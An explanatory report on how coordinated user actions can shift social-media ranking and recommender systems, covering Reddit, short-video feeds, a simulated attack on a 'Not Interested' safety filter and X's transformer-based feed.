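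At the point of greatest effect, articles with the first message ranked an average of 25 places lower, out of 300, than those without a message. Matias had expected this message to push articles up the rankings by attracting more comments. Reddit's first page usually showed fewer than ten articles, so a drop of this size could hide an article from most readers. Both messages lowered vote scores, but the one that mentioned voting had no clear effect on rank.

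The 25-place drop comes from an analysis that Matias designed after seeing that the planned one showed no effect. The planned analysis compared only the highest rank each article reached. The later one followed 516 articles over time and adjusted for the other articles with messages on the same list. The drop is plausible, but a new experiment would have to confirm it.

A shared prompt changed the readers' behaviour in a similar way, and the ranking changed with it, even though the readers had not agreed to act together. Reddit's published code, though incomplete and out of date, ranked posts by their votes and age. A live system can therefore respond to small changes in behaviour without a complex model. The audit *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) tracked another of Reddit's shared lists, r/popular, for 11 months and found that the recent rate of comments influenced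 a post's rank.

People's reactions can also magnify a campaign before any model learns from it. Matias cites an earlier experiment on a website that showed ratings to readers. A single positive rating from the researchers raised final ratings by 25% on average.

In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied an experiment on the personalised feed of a large short-video platform that wanted people to go to bed earlier. For one week in 2022, the platform boosted, for a random 10% of users, videos of celebrities telling viewers to sleep. The boost changed only about 0.25% of these users' daily recommendations, but their late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%. Some of the increase lasted for weeks after the boost ended.

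Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned from users' reactions that they wanted more celebrity content and related videos. The table shows how many more videos of several kinds it recommended to these users than to the others.

| Category | During the campaign | Over the next eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Games | +7.3% | +6.8% |
| Celebrity entertainment | +4.9% | +2.1% |
| Film and television | +4.2% | +1.7% |
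| Food | −0.3% | +0.3% |
| Cars | −1.5% | −2.5% |

Games gained more than celebrity entertainment, although the platform had not tried to promote them. Each increase came partly from people watching more videos. Celebrity content hardly changed as a share of all recommendations. Its largest relative increase in any user group was 1.7%, from roughly 1.58% to 1.61% of their feeds, which is about the size of the margin of error. The result is therefore better evidence that the recommender is sensitive than that it can be steered.

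The platform also applied the boost itself, and Luo and colleagues measured its effect only on the users who received it. They acknowledge that the altered data could have influenced the other 90% of users through the shared parts of the model. They expect this influence was limited because the platform's description of each user depends mainly on that person's own history.

### A weak point outside the ranking model

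A collective may not need to influence the ranking model. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) studies a safety filter that relies on the "Not Interested" button. One model ranks videos, and another estimates how likely a user is to flag each one. The filter removes all videos whose estimated risk is above a limit and replaces them with videos the user has already watched and not flagged. The platform sets one limit for everyone, just strict enough to keep the average share of flagged videos below a target.

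Suppose a platform has 4,000 users. Ordinary users would flag 0.5% of the videos on their lists, and the platform wants an average of at most 0.4%, so its filter has to remove a fifth of the unwanted videos. If 40 users, or 1%, agree to flag 10% of what they see, they add 0.1 percentage points to the average. The filter then has to lower everyone else's rate to about 0.3%, which means removing two fifths of the unwanted videos instead of one fifth. It can do this only by setting a stricter limit, which also removes many videos that people would have enjoyed.

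De Toni and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If *K* of the *Q* users whose feedback sets the limit belong to the collective, the expected share of unwanted videos for everyone else is at most

max(0, α − r × K/(Q + 1)),

where α is the platform's target and *r* is the share of videos on members' lists that they have flagged. In the example, this gives 0.4% − 10% × 40/4,001, or 0.3%. The collective therefore makes the feed safer for other people but less useful.

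To keep *r* high, members have to flag videos that remain on their lists as the filter becomes stricter. The best choices are those that the platform's own model rates safest. When 1% of users followed this strategy and each flagged at most 1% of their videos, ranking quality for everyone else fell by up to 20%, which the underlying formula implies is 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100. When the group flagged 10% of its videos, other users had already seen up to 80% of the videos recommended to them.

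Real users could not see the platform's risk estimates, so these results are worst cases. De Toni and colleagues also tested strategies that use only information users can see. When 0.2% of users flagged 10% of their videos, ranking quality fell by about 10 points if they knew the risk estimates, but by only about 2 points if they flagged the most-liked videos.

The collective could also make the whole service worse, but it could not hide a particular kind of video. When members flagged every video with a certain tag, that tag lost no more exposure than when they flagged the same number of videos at random. This is because the filter sets its limit from the total number of flags, regardless of what the flagged videos have in common.

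This was a simulation using data from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, not a test on its live service. The researchers kept the ranking model, the graph recommender LightGCL, fixed and recalculated only the filter's limit. Platforms can add the same filter to any ranking model, so one that used it with EASE would have the same weakness as one that used it with a language model. Giving each user a separate limit, based only on their own flags, almost eliminated the repeated videos and restored much of the lost quality.

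### The models that platforms run

X's For You feed is the clearest public example of a large social feed that has moved to a transformer. X (2026) states in the documentation for its published code that a "Grok-based transformer model" ranks all the posts in the feed. Grok is the language model of X's sister company xAI. X released the code in January 2026, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops*, and updated it in May. Social Media Today quotes Elon Musk as saying that the feed had been "purely AI" driven since November, presumably November 2025.

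X adapted the code for its transformer from Grok-1, an earlier version of the Grok language model, but the recommender doesn't necessarily read posts as text or use what Grok learned from text. In the terms used for the other systems, it is a transformer recommender and possibly also a language-model-based one.

Like X, Deezer has deployed a transformer, and the survey by Wang and colleagues lists systems with language models at ByteDance, Kuaishou and Amazon. But a campaign could affect a language model that only prepares item descriptions very differently from one that ranks the items.

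The ranking model is also only one part of a feed. On X, some posts come from accounts the user follows, and a separate retrieval model finds others from the rest of the platform. Further steps filter the posts. Suppose the retrieval model selects 1,000 posts for a user, and a campaign's post ranks 1,500th. The transformer that ranks the feed never scores that post for this user, so it doesn't matter how easily the campaign could have influenced it. If the campaign grows and the post moves into the top 1,000, its exposure could jump even if both models respond gradually.

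Safeguards against manipulation are harder to study because platforms keep many of the details secret. Reddit, for example, obscured part of its ranking code to make manipulation harder. X has published its code, but in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann argues that the new version is less transparent than it seems. Earlier versions contained explicit preferences that anyone could read, such as one for Musk's own posts. In a transformer, such preferences can be hidden in the learned numbers. Fans would therefore find it harder to plan a campaign from the code alone, even if the model were easier to steer.

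### Before and after a change of model

None of these studies compared similar campaigns before and after a platform replaced its ranking system, although researchers could in principle have done so when X replaced its own.

Matias's experiment nearly compared the same messages under two ranking algorithms by accident, because Reddit changed its algorithm soon after the experiment began on 27 November 2016. On 6 December, Reddit also stopped capping the vote scores it displayed, according to an interim report by CivilServant (2017), the project whose software ran the experiment. Matias left out the data from before 7 December, and the full rankings are available only from January 2017. The study therefore can't show whether the messages would have had a different effect under the old algorithm.

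A before-and-after comparison would also be hard to interpret. Platforms may change their filters along with their models, and fans learn from earlier campaigns. If a campaign worked better on X in 2026 than in 2024, the transformer would be only one possible reason.

A platform introducing a new model could run a better test by training the old and new models on the same data, including a campaign's clicks, and randomly assigning users outside the campaign to one model or the other. Comparing how many users in each group received the campaign's post would show which model was easier to steer. But once people started reacting to the post, clicks from one group could influence the other group's model. The platform could avoid this by counting only the first recommendations after both models had trained on the campaign's data.
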